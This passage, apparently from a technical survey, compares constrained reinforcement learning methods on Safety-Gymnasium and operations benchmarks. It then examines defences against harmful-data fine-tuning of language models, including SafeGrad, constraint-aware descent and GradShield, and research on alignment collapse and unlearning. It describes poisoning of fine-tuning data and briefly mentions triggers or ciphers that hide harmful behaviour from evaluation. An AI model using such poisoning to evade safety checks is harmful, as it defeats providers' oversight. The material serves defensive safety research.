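The experiments above mostly used different tasks, step sizes and starting policies, so their violation rates can't be compared directly. A fair comparison requires training every method for the same time, on the same tasks and under the same cost limit. Researchers usually do this on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues built. The four navigation and five locomotion tasks relevant here all limit the average cost per episode to 25.

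Each navigation task combines one of two small robots, Point or Car, with one of two jobs, Goal or Button. In Goal, the robot drives past hazards to a series of positions. In Button, it has to touch whichever of several buttons is currently highlighted. Some layouts also contain fragile vases or moving obstacles. Because the layout is random, the same policy can commit few safety violations in one episode and many in the next.

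The locomotion tasks reward a simulated body for moving forward quickly and add to the cost when it exceeds a speed threshold. The bodies are a four-legged ant, a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a humanoid and a swimmer. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so they conflict directly.

Locomotion limits are easier to keep than navigation limits, even though unconstrained PPO generally exceeds the locomotion limits by far more. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, CPO stayed within the limit on all five locomotion tasks and exceeded it on all four navigation tasks. The size of PPO's excess shows how far the reward pulls a policy past the limit, not how hard it is to prevent this. A robot that is moving too fast only has to slow down, whereas one heading for a hazard must have learned to recognise it and find another way.

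### How CSPO corrects a violation

The broadest recent comparison on these tasks comes from *CSPO*, in which Ayoub Belouadah, Sylvain Kubler and Yves Le Traon also present a new method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization. CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction for dual lag. Let g be the current cost minus the limit and ∇g its gradient. Whenever g is positive, CSPO replaces the multiplier λ with

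λ + αg/‖∇g‖²,

where α is a number between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from projection. The shortest step back to the estimated safety boundary has length g/‖∇g‖, so a given violation needs a longer step where the cost is flatter. CSPO adds a penalty whose gradient equals a fraction α of that step. Dividing by ‖∇g‖² also makes the correction independent of the units of cost. Multiplying the cost and its limit by ten leaves the correction unchanged, but it would make the gradient of an ordinary quadratic penalty a hundred times as large.

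In the one-parameter example, the correction with α = 0.85 lowers the first peak of θ from 2.18 to 1.99. It works like the proportional term of a PID controller, with a gain that depends on the slope of the cost. The correction vanishes at the limit, so it does not move the constrained optimum, and λ still has to reach 4 by itself. Belouadah and his co-authors prove that a small step reduces the violation whenever the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward gradient may still outweigh the correction.

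### Twelve methods on nine tasks

The comparison covers CSPO and eleven other methods, each trained for 10 million steps in five separate runs. The final cost is the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the values) over the last 100 of 500 training epochs. Each epoch is 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes. The table gives results for six of the methods. PID is PPO with the PID-controlled multiplier, and EPO is a penalty method in which a separate network sets the penalty.

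| Method | Locomotion tasks within limit (of 5) | Navigation tasks within limit (of 4) | Costs above the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 5 | 4 | none |
| EPO | 5 | 3 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO | 5 | 1 | 28.3, 28.9, 34.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3 | 2 | 25.5, 25.8, 26.8, 30.5 |
| PID | 3 | 2 | 25.1, 25.3, 26.4, 32.7 |
| IPO | 1 | 0 | eight, from 25.6 to 34.7 |

Many of the misses are small. Three of Lagrangian PPO's four are between 2% and 7% over the limit, and two of PID's are about 1% or less. Lagrangian PPO's 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the limit on only two tasks, PointGoal (within) and the swimmer (over), so its score of five out of nine could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

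The results for the two barrier methods are firmer. C-TRPO's three misses are 13% to 39% over the limit, and none of its intervals crosses 25. Six of IPO's eight misses are also clear. IPO did poorly even in locomotion, where C-TRPO always complied, so not all barrier methods fail there. However, IPO used the same penalty setting on all nine tasks, and better tuning might have improved its results.

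Of the six methods, only CSPO was clearly within the limit on every task. It earned a reward of 23.8 on PointGoal, compared with 23.1 for APPO, which combines PPO with an augmented Lagrangian. On PointButton it earned 10.2, compared with 9.1 for Lagrangian PPO. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. On the half-cheetah task, C-TRPO earned more reward than CSPO, with 2,749 at a cost of 15.3 compared with 2,008 at almost the same cost.

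A policy can also meet the cost limit while learning very little. PID met the limit on CarGoal with a cost of 24.6, but its reward was 6.2, less than a quarter of CSPO's 27.1. Counting compliant tasks would treat these two policies as equally good.

CSPO's developers ran all twelve methods themselves. They set α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, but kept the older methods' listed penalty weights the same for both. CSPO and Lagrangian PPO shared a starting multiplier and multiplier step size, so their comparison is fairly even. APPO had its own penalty weight of 0.2, so its penalty differed from CSPO's in strength as well as scaling. CSPO's lead over APPO therefore does not isolate the benefit of scaling by the gradient, although the developers argue that it does.

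### Violations during training

Final costs reveal nothing about how a policy got there, so *CSPO* introduces three measures of behaviour during training:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, not counting the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward when the violation began.

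The next table gives the number of epochs over the limit, out of the 350 that count, followed by the time to safety.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | Lagrangian PPO | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 66, 3.1 | 116, 4.1 | 112, 7.1 | 144, 6.5 |
| PointButton | 104, 3.7 | 145, 5.2 | 83, 5.1 | 125, 5.0 |
| Ant | 123, 5.2 | 139, 4.6 | 122, 14.0 | 135, 8.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 40, 8.2 | 84, 3.2 | 110, 26.3 | 118, 9.3 |

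Lagrangian PPO finished the half-cheetah task with a cost of 24.6, which is within the limit. During training, however, a typical violation lasted 26 epochs, or more than half a million steps. A violation that long could cause a great deal of damage on a physical robot. CSPO did better, but on the ant task it was over the limit in about 35% of the epochs, even though its final cost was 24.5.

With the ant, CSPO and Lagrangian PPO spent almost the same number of epochs over the limit. Dividing that number by each method's time to safety suggests that CSPO had roughly 24 short violations and Lagrangian PPO roughly 9 long ones. Short violations are preferable if damage builds up while a violation continues, but CSPO's more frequent violations may be more dangerous if each crossing of the limit can break something.

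The paper reports recovery for six methods, and CSPO had the shortest time to safety on six of the nine tasks. APPO was fastest on the other three and close behind CSPO on several of the six. Most of the improvement over Lagrangian PPO seems to come from adding any immediate penalty to the multiplier, and less from the gradient scaling. By design, the scaling slows recovery where the cost is steeper. On the half-cheetah task, CSPO took 4.2 epochs to recover where the cost was flattest and 7.5 where it was steepest.

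The methods differ less in reward preservation. For CSPO, it was between 0.96 and 1.01 on every task except the swimmer, where it was 0.91. For Lagrangian PPO, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.85 on three tasks, so the policy lost at least 15% of its reward in recovering. Reward preservation is a ratio, so it is unreliable when rewards are near zero or negative, as they were for PID on CarButton. For example, a policy whose reward improves from −1.0 to −0.8 has a reward preservation of 0.8, which looks like a loss.

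None of the three measures records the size of a violation. An epoch with an average cost of 26 counts the same as one with an average of 200.

### Does PID control reduce violations?

OmniSafe is the software library that CSPO's developers used for their comparison. Its *Case Study* examines the size of violations by plotting rewards and costs from all training episodes on four tasks, with five runs per method. Lagrangian PPO and CPO earned the most reward in one comparison but had large swings in cost, especially Lagrangian PPO. PID control markedly reduced the largest violations. However, the plots are a poor guide to how bad a single episode can get, because they leave out every point more than three standard deviations from the mean, and those points may include the worst violations.

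Ji and colleagues also found that PID control made extreme costs rarer. In *CSPO*'s recovery data, PID recovered faster than the ordinary multiplier on seven of the nine tasks, but it also spent more epochs over the limit on seven of the nine. Both results make sense for a well-damped controller, which keeps the cost so close to the limit that noise can easily carry it across, but not far. A developer who mainly fears large violations therefore has good reason to use PID control, though one who needs fewer violations should probably set a stricter limit instead.

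### Repeating the comparison

Ji and colleagues tested several of the same methods in 2023 on what appear to be the same nine tasks, using a different code library. The table compares the final costs of Lagrangian PPO and CPO on the navigation tasks, with the 2023 figures converted from multiples of the limit.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO, 2023 | Lagrangian PPO, 2026 | CPO, 2023 | CPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
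| CarButton | 11.8 | 25.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| CarGoal | 9.8 | 26.8 | 40.8 | 27.4 |
| PointButton | 33.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 25.0 |
| PointGoal | 37.5 | 22.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |

Between the two papers, Lagrangian PPO went from compliant to non-compliant on both Car tasks and from non-compliant to compliant on both Point tasks. Whether it stays within the limit in navigation evidently depends on details of the code and settings that neither paper was designed to test. CPO's navigation results were more consistently poor, with seven of the eight over the limit and the other exactly at it.

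PCPO was again conservative, earning less reward than CPO on all nine tasks in 2023 and, in 2026, on PointGoal and with the ant, the hopper and the humanoid. The OmniSafe plots show the same pattern. These results fit the earlier explanation that projection cancels much of each step near the boundary.

### Operations problems

All of these tests involve simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead provides nine environments based on industrial planning. An agent might decide which power generators to switch on, when to service compressors, or how to blend raw materials to meet a product specification. The safety cost penalises violations such as overfilled tanks or overloaded power lines. Most of the problems contain no randomness, so an optimisation program can compute the best attainable reward, which is unknown for the robot tasks.

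Their main results cover eight algorithms on eight problems, again with a cost limit of 25. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier complied on five problems, the most of any method, and CPO complied on four. The order was reversed in the 2023 robot tests, where CPO complied on five of the nine tasks and Lagrangian TRPO on only four, the fewest of the eight constrained methods, although one of its misses was by just 1%. On all but one of the planning problems, some other algorithm was at least as good as CPO on both reward and cost.

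On three of the eight problems, one in blending and two in production scheduling, no algorithm came within 35% of the best reward while keeping the cost below 25. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to constraints that change abruptly. For example, a slightly larger batch may occupy a machine that a later job needs, which makes the whole schedule infeasible. The cost gradient shows little sign of such a jump beforehand, so every method that relies on it performs worse. Ramanujam and colleagues did not test CSPO, C-TRPO or IPO. CSPO's developers expect its scaling to work less well when costs are sparse or discontinuous, so its first place on the robot tasks may not carry over to these problems.

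Training results were also a poor guide to evaluation results on some of the planning problems. For two algorithms on the compressor problem, the cost in the last training epoch differed from the cost in evaluation by more than 100 and more than 30%.

Across tasks, algorithms that learn from stored past experience seem to meet constraints less often than those that use only fresh data. In *SafeOR-Gym*, the three algorithms that use stored experience met the constraints on two, one and one of the eight problems, while the five that use only fresh data met them on three to five. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with stored experience on CarButton, whichever multiplier update they used. The underlying learning algorithm may therefore matter more than the rule that adjusts the multiplier, which is the focus of most papers on constrained training.

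## Constraining the weight updates when a language model is fine-tuned

Some companies fine-tune a language model on a customer's data and host the result. They control every weight update but not the data, which may contain harmful examples that the customer included by accident or on purpose.

Measuring the safety cost at every step is easier here than for a robot, because it takes no new episodes. A provider can store safety prompts with safe answers, then compute the probability of those answers and its gradient in a single forward and backward pass. But a model that gives the stored answers high probability may still write something harmful when it composes its own.

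The defences below mostly train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the model's own weights. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts only about 262,000 numbers. Fine-tuning therefore needs far fewer computing resources. The change also stays separate from the original model, so the provider can modify it after training.

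### SafeGrad: projecting the task gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at each step. The task gradient u comes from the customer's data. The safety gradient s comes from a safety loss, which is the KL divergence between the starting model's answers to safety prompts and the current model's. If u · s is negative, a step that improves the task makes the model less safe. SafeGrad then replaces u with

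u′ = u − (u · s/‖s‖²) s,

which is the part of u at right angles to s.

Suppose the task gradient is (3, −2) and the safety gradient s is (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, which is negative, so they conflict. Since ‖s‖² is 5, the corrected gradient is (3, −2) + 0.2 × (1, 2) = (3.2, −1.6), and a small step against this gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient, with a default weight of 1, giving (4.2, 0.4). With a step size of η, the safety loss then falls by about 5η.

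Adding the two original gradients would give (4, 0) and lower the safety loss by 4η, nearly as much as SafeGrad does. The projection matters when the task gradient is large. With a task gradient of (30, −20), the sum would raise the safety loss by 5η, but SafeGrad would still lower it by 5η.

Yi and colleagues measured how the conflict between the gradients depends on the data. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Even in the last case the angle was only 99°, so the gradients were far from opposite, and the damage comes from repeating a slightly unsafe step many times.

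In tests of SafeGrad on sentiment classification with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, a quarter of the training examples were harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful prompts after SafeGrad and to 53.8% after undefended fine-tuning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 93.9% with SafeGrad and 94.0% without it. SafeGrad needs few safety prompts because the KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next words. With only 10 safety prompts, 4.6% of answers were unsafe in a test with 10% harmful data, compared with 31.5% for a version that only trained on the stored refusals.

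### Four other ways to restrict the update

Entesari and Fazlyab compare SafeGrad and their own method with several earlier defences, four of which restrict the fine-tuning update in other ways.

SaLoRA computes a safety direction from safety data before fine-tuning starts, then removes the component along that direction from every gradient. It computes the direction only once, so the direction may no longer be right after the model has changed.

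SafeLoRA is applied only after fine-tuning. It projects the adapter, in selected layers, onto a subspace associated with safety. This requires no further training and no safety data.

AsFT adds a penalty to the loss for the part of the adapter orthogonal to an alignment direction, which discourages movement in all other directions. SaLoRA does nearly the reverse, ruling out movement along one direction.

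Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, and an added term pulls the model back toward its safe starting point. In the comparison below, it takes 900 steps on the customer's data for every 100 on safety data, so harm can build up over many steps before the next round of safety training.

Neither these four methods nor SafeGrad sets a limit on how much safety the model can lose, so a provider who uses them finds out the size of the loss only from the evaluation.

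### Constraint-aware descent

Entesari and Fazlyab do set a limit. Let g(θ) be the safety cost minus its limit, so that the constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0. They apply the condition behind control barrier functions, which the previous sections used for a robot's actions, to the model's weights. If d is the direction in which the weights move, it must satisfy

∇g · d ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. As with the robot, this slows the approach to the limit. If the model is already over the limit, g is positive and the cost has to fall.

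Ordinary fine-tuning moves in the direction −∇L. The method chooses the nearest direction that meets the condition. If −∇L already meets it, nothing changes. Otherwise the shortest correction runs along ∇g, so the solution has the form d = −∇L − λ∇g. Substituting this into the condition, with equality, gives

−∇g · ∇L − λ‖∇g‖² = −κg,

and therefore

λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L)/‖∇g‖².

As in CPO, the method computes λ afresh at every step, which avoids dual lag.

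Suppose the proposed direction −∇L is (2, 1), the constraint gradient is (1, 0) and κ = 5. When g is −0.1, the first component may be at most 0.5, so the direction becomes (0.5, 1). When g is +0.1, the constraint is violated and the first component may be at most −0.5, so the direction becomes (−0.5, 1), which moves the model back toward satisfying the constraint. The second component has no effect on safety, so it stays the same and the model continues to learn the task.

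In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η, the inverse of the step size. The condition then requires the predicted cost after the step, g + η∇g · d, to be at most zero, which makes the update identical to PCPO's projection in parameter distance. A single step may use up the whole remaining margin, and after a violation a single step is meant to bring the cost back to the limit. A smaller κ would make the approach to the limit more gradual. With half that value, for example, each step could use up only half of the remaining margin.

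The guarantee holds for exact gradients and very small steps. Estimates of g and ∇g from random batches of data contain errors, and Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to g to allow for them. Their experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. If the corrected direction passes through AdamW, the resulting weight update may no longer satisfy the condition.

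### The limit they enforce

The constraint is meant to restrict the share of bad cases. At most α = 5% of the safety prompts may have a drop Z of more than τ = 0.1 in the log-probability of the safe answer. This share changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore count each prompt as

max(1 + β(Z − τ), 0)

and require the average of these values to be at most α. Each value is at least 1 whenever Z exceeds τ, so the average can't be smaller than the share of bad cases.

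With the paper's settings, β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the formula simplifies to 10 × max(Z, 0). The constraint then requires the average drop, with improvements counted as zero, to be at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of the prompts can then have a drop above 0.1. This is still effectively a limit on an average, but unlike with an ordinary average, gains on easy prompts can't offset losses on hard ones. It doesn't concentrate on the worst cases, though, because a prompt with a slight drop has the same weight in the gradient as one with a severe drop.

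The exact limit made little difference on sentiment classification, where varying α from 0.01 to 0.2 and τ from 0 to 0.2 left the share of harmful answers between 0.30 and 0.35, with no consistent trend. Each step estimates the constraint from only 10 safety prompts, so sampling noise may matter more than the exact limit. The published results include the share of harmful answers and task accuracy but not the share of safety prompts above the threshold, so they don't show whether the 5% limit held.

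### Tests with half the data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sentiment classification, news classification and the GSM8K school mathematics problems. They made 20 passes through the training data, half of which was harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Share of harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
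|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| No defence | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| SaLoRA | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| Lisa | 0.532 | 0.290 |
| SafeGrad | 0.495 | 0.542 |
| Constraint-aware descent | 0.360 | 0.267 |
| SafeLoRA | 0.358 | 0.135 |
| AsFT | 0.348 | 0.138 |

SaLoRA gave no protection. SafeLoRA and AsFT kept the harmful share at its starting level, but the model was less accurate than before fine-tuning, so they did this by preventing it from learning. SafeGrad preserved most of the accuracy gain and about half of the safety that undefended training lost.

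Constraint-aware descent is the only method in the table that raised accuracy without a clear increase in harm. However, the gain of 0.097 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.110 over the three runs. The model had also scored 0.280 before Entesari and Fazlyab gave it safety training, so fine-tuning did little more than recover the accuracy lost in that training. When only 5% of the examples were harmful, the model learned more reliably, with an accuracy of 0.395 and a standard deviation of 0.005. But the method enforced the limit on harm less tightly, and the harmful share rose slightly to 0.386.

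The evidence on safety is stronger. In all nine combinations of model and task, the harmful share ended within 0.010 of its starting value, whereas undefended fine-tuning raised it by between 0.11 and 0.29. On the two classification tasks, accuracy was only slightly lower than with undefended fine-tuning. For sentiment with Qwen-3.5-4B, for example, it was 0.957 compared with 0.973.

SafeGrad did much worse here than in the tests by Yi and colleagues. The higher share of harmful data explains only part of the gap, because SafeGrad's harmful share was still 0.461 when a quarter of the mathematics data was harmful, as in their hardest test. The two papers also used different models, adapter sizes, training lengths and harm classifiers, any of which could explain the rest.

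### A limit relative to the starting model

The Llama model gave harmful answers to 79% of the test prompts before fine-tuning and to between 78% and 79% after fine-tuning with constraint-aware descent. The method worked as designed, since its limit is relative to the starting model, but the fine-tuned model was still unsafe.

The high starting level was a side effect of the experiment's safety training, in which the models learned from 5,000 answers labelled safe. This training lowered the harmful share from 0.430 to 0.350 for Qwen-3.5-4B, but raised it from 0.434 to 0.546 for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 0.553 to 0.786 for Llama. A provider should therefore measure the starting model's absolute level of harm before adopting a relative limit.

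A safer starting model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Entesari and Fazlyab also applied their method to models safety-trained with Antibody, a defence that changes both the safety training and the later fine-tuning. The table gives the harmful share before constraint-aware descent and its range across the three tasks afterwards.

| Model with Antibody safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
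| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.204 | 0.347–0.378 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.224 | 0.341–0.444 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.426 | 0.543–0.641 |

The harmful share rose by at least 0.11 in every case. Qwen-3.5-4B ended at about the same level as it had from the less safe start. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the probability of the stored answers doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and that τ needed retuning for the new starting models. The first explanation is more worrying for a provider, because it would mean that the model could satisfy the constraint on the stored answers and still become more willing to help with harmful requests.

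### The primal-dual variant

Constraint-aware descent takes about twice as long per step as plain fine-tuning because it needs a separate backward pass for ∇g. SafeGrad takes 2.4 times as long and AsFT 3.7 times, while Lisa adds almost no time. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a primal-dual version to avoid the extra pass.

On Qwen-3.5-4B, the primal-dual version had a harmful share of 0.380 on mathematics, compared with 0.303 for constraint-aware descent. On news classification the figures were 0.346 and 0.324, and on sentiment 0.311 and 0.317. Task accuracy differed by at most 0.015.

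This is only weak evidence for the more expensive method. Constraint-aware descent had a harmful share of 0.303 on mathematics here but 0.360 in the main results above, so its own results vary almost as much as the two methods differ. Neither version learned any mathematics here either, with accuracies of 0.155 and 0.140, both below the starting model's. A provider with a limited budget could reasonably try the primal-dual version first.

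### The argument from curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that projections, gradient filters and other first-order constraints offer only temporary protection. They start from the premise that safe behaviour is sensitive to relatively few directions in parameter space. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately ½ Δ · FΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on safe answers. CPO uses the same kind of matrix to measure KL divergence. If a few directions account for most of F, a change along them greatly reduces safety, while a change in any other direction has almost no effect.

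The gradient of a harmless task may have almost no component in the sensitive directions, which makes fine-tuning look safe. But the gradient changes as the model moves. After training for a time t (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), the weights have changed by approximately

−t∇L + (t²/2) ∇²L ∇L,

where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and both derivatives refer to the starting point. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. In that case, the model's movement along them grows as t², and the loss of safety, which depends on the square of that movement, grows as t⁴.

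A two-parameter example shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy and the safety cost 50y², with training starting at x = y = 0. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x, which does not affect the safety cost. But the slope of the loss with respect to y is −x, so as x grows, training also pushes y upward. At times 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, y is about 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08, and the safety cost is about 0.001, 0.02 and 0.33. Each doubling of the time multiplies the safety cost by about 16.

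### Assumptions and evidence

Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model matches the ideal safe behaviour exactly, though they show that a weaker condition is enough. They also assume that a few directions dominate F, that the initial gradient has almost no component along them, and that the curvature term has a non-negligible one. From these assumptions, they conclude that the loss of safety grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training.

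The proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss of safety is an approximation whose error can grow as the cube of the distance travelled, and so as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can cancel the effect the theorem is supposed to establish. The fourth-power law does hold when this error is small enough, as in the example above, where the loss of safety depends on y alone. A harmless first step doesn't guarantee a harmless path, whatever the exact power.

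Their experiments support some of the assumptions but do not test the growth law. In two small models, a few directions did dominate F. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on seven data sets and calculated how much the resulting weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally larger for the data sets that did more damage. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. They did not measure how the damage grew over time or test any defence.

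The effect of training on harmless data also varied greatly between the models. An automated judge rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. Training all the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1.24 to 3.42, but raised the score of a three-billion-parameter Llama model only from 1.11 to 1.38. Training the Llama model with LoRA did not raise its score. Calling safety loss inevitable is therefore too strong even for these experiments.

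### Measuring the constraint again at each step

The theorem applies to plain gradient descent that starts where the gradient looks safe. It doesn't cover methods that change the steps during training, and Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that track the sensitive directions as they change.

Constraint-aware descent recalculates g and ∇g at every step. In the two-parameter example, suppose the limit on the safety cost is 0.02, the step size is 0.1 and κ = 10. The cost is 0.031 after the third step, above the limit, because the method treats the curved cost as a straight line. It falls to 0.021 on the fourth step and 0.020 on the fifth. Without the constraint, it would have reached 0.505 by the fifth step. x keeps growing by about 0.1 per step, so the model continues to learn its task. Curvature still causes errors within a single step, but they no longer build up over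 training.

The tests by Entesari and Fazlyab are consistent with this. Their method kept the harmful share close to its starting value over about 2,000 steps, provided the starting model had received the standard safety training. However, half of their data was harmful and so conflicted with safety from the first step, while the curvature argument is mainly about data that seems harmless at first. A direct test would apply the method to harmless data and track any decline in safety throughout training.

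The curvature argument is a better objection to methods that identify the sensitive directions once, such as SaLoRA, but the theorem alone doesn't show that they fail. In the example, removing the y component from every gradient would keep y at zero. A fixed projection fails only if the sensitive directions change during training or if it missed some of them at the start. Recalculating them occasionally may be a reasonable compromise. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for the opposite problem, where safety training damages a model's general abilities. They estimate the directions that matter for those abilities from a small set of general data, remove them from each safety gradient, and refresh the estimate at regular intervals. This gave a better balance of safety and ability than standard training, though they present the method as a local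 approximation with no overall guarantee.

Methods of this kind can respond only to harm that their safety cost measures. Recalculating the gradient at each step doesn't remove this limit, which may be why the models with Antibody's safety training became less safe.

### When all the data is harmless

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly harmless data can undo safety training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, until neither model gave an unsafe answer on a standard test. They then trained all the weights on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. Afterwards, the Llama model gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of the test prompts and the Qwen model to 67.5%.

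General abilities declined too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, the Llama model's score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. This drop suggests that the training damaged the model as a whole. The Qwen model's score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%, so its results are better evidence that safety is more fragile than other abilities.

If conflicting gradients caused the collapse, choosing examples with little conflict should prevent it. Guo and colleagues ranked the instructions by conflict in two ways and trained three versions of Llama on the 100 with the least conflict. The share of unsafe answers still rose to between 53% and 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for randomly chosen instructions. Avoiding conflict helped somewhat in most cases but never prevented the collapse. They chose the examples before training, so the result is compatible with the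 curvature argument that conflict can develop later.

SafeGrad projects the task gradient only when it detects a conflict with the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues found no conflict on average for harmless data, so the projection would do little at first, and safety would depend mainly on the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds at every step. In principle, constraint-aware descent suits this case better because it responds to any rise in the safety cost. But the main tests of both methods start at 5% harmful data, and neither has been shown to prevent a safety collapse on purely harmless data.

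### Why refusals disappear and come back

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. After training on the 100 instructions, safe answers were 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one of the final layer's weight matrices as they had been before, while answers to science questions were about 1.2 times as sensitive.

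Replacing the damaged model's internal state after its final layer with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the difference between refusing and complying. But the state after the final layer almost completely determines the next word, so copying it from the safe model would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the final layer is responsible.

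The speed of recovery is more convincing. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the Llama model's answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. The model must therefore have kept most of what it needs to refuse. This suggests that a provider could repair the model with a few safety examples at the end of fine-tuning, then check that it hasn't started to refuse harmless requests.

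LoRA also reduces the damage, but by less as the training data grows. With the Llama model, the share of unsafe answers was 11.0% after 100 instructions and 31.2% after 5,000. Training all the weights gave 59.6% and 67.6%. A provider who tests an adapter only on a small sample of the customer's data could therefore underestimate the risk.

### Choosing the data instead of correcting the step

A provider can also leave the update rule alone and remove the examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the size of an example's gradient can help identify them. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from a harmless collection of instructions and varied how they chose them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

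| Choice of examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Medium gradients | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

Examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, which differ sharply from the longer style the models had learned. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but the models learned slightly less. Bach and colleagues also report that shortening the large gradients was not enough, so the examples themselves seem to be a problem. Unlike the constraint methods, selecting examples this way needs no safety data, but it does not limit how much safety is lost, and even the medium-gradient examples caused some loss.

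*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines filtering with a test of the finished model. The provider first fine-tunes on all of the customer's data and releases the model if it passes a safety evaluation. If the model fails, GradShield scores each example by how much an update on it would lower a measure of safety. This measure is the model's preference for starting its answer to a harmful prompt with "I", as in a refusal, over "Sure". The provider removes the examples with the worst scores, trains again from the original model, and checks the new model's safety and task performance. If several rounds fail, the provider rejects the job.

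GradShield kept the success rate of harmful requests below 6% in the experiments, usually after a single round of filtering. The score uses only the starting model's gradients, so it can miss conflicts that develop during training, but the provider has another chance to catch them in the evaluation at the end. Hu and colleagues assume that this evaluation is reliable and exclude data that hides harmful behaviour behind a secret trigger or a cipher. A customer who used either could still obtain a harmful model that passes the evaluation.

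## Unlearning, and how quickly further training undoes it

The constraint methods described so far change each training step or each action, so somebody has to keep applying them. Unlearning changes the model's weights once, to remove particular knowledge or a particular capability. Anyone who trains the model later starts from the changed weights, but unlearning adds nothing to their update rule.

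In the one-parameter example, unconstrained gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes θ from 1 to 1.4 in one step and to about 2.79 in ten. Unlearning changes only the starting point, and starting twice as far from 3 delays θ by only about three steps. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so θ crosses the limit of 1 on the fourth step if it starts at −1 and on the seventh if it starts at −5.

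A language model has billions of parameters, and whoever trains it next may have a quite different objective. Only experiments can show whether forgotten knowledge returns as readily under those conditions.

### How the main methods work

Developers collect a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that data would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large language model. Developers therefore fine-tune the existing model on a forget loss, usually combined with a retain loss.

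Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses ordinary training by minimising

L_GA = E[log π(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the average runs over the forget set. This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. The push does not weaken either. When a model chooses among several answers, the slope of log p with respect to an answer's raw score is 1 − p. In ordinary training p approaches 1 and the slope fades to zero. In gradient ascent p approaches 0, so the slope is steepest when there is nothing left to forget.

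Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the result as catastrophic collapse. The model drifts quickly from its starting point, loses its general abilities and writes gibberish. Their own method, negative preference optimisation or NPO, minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)],

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

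W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

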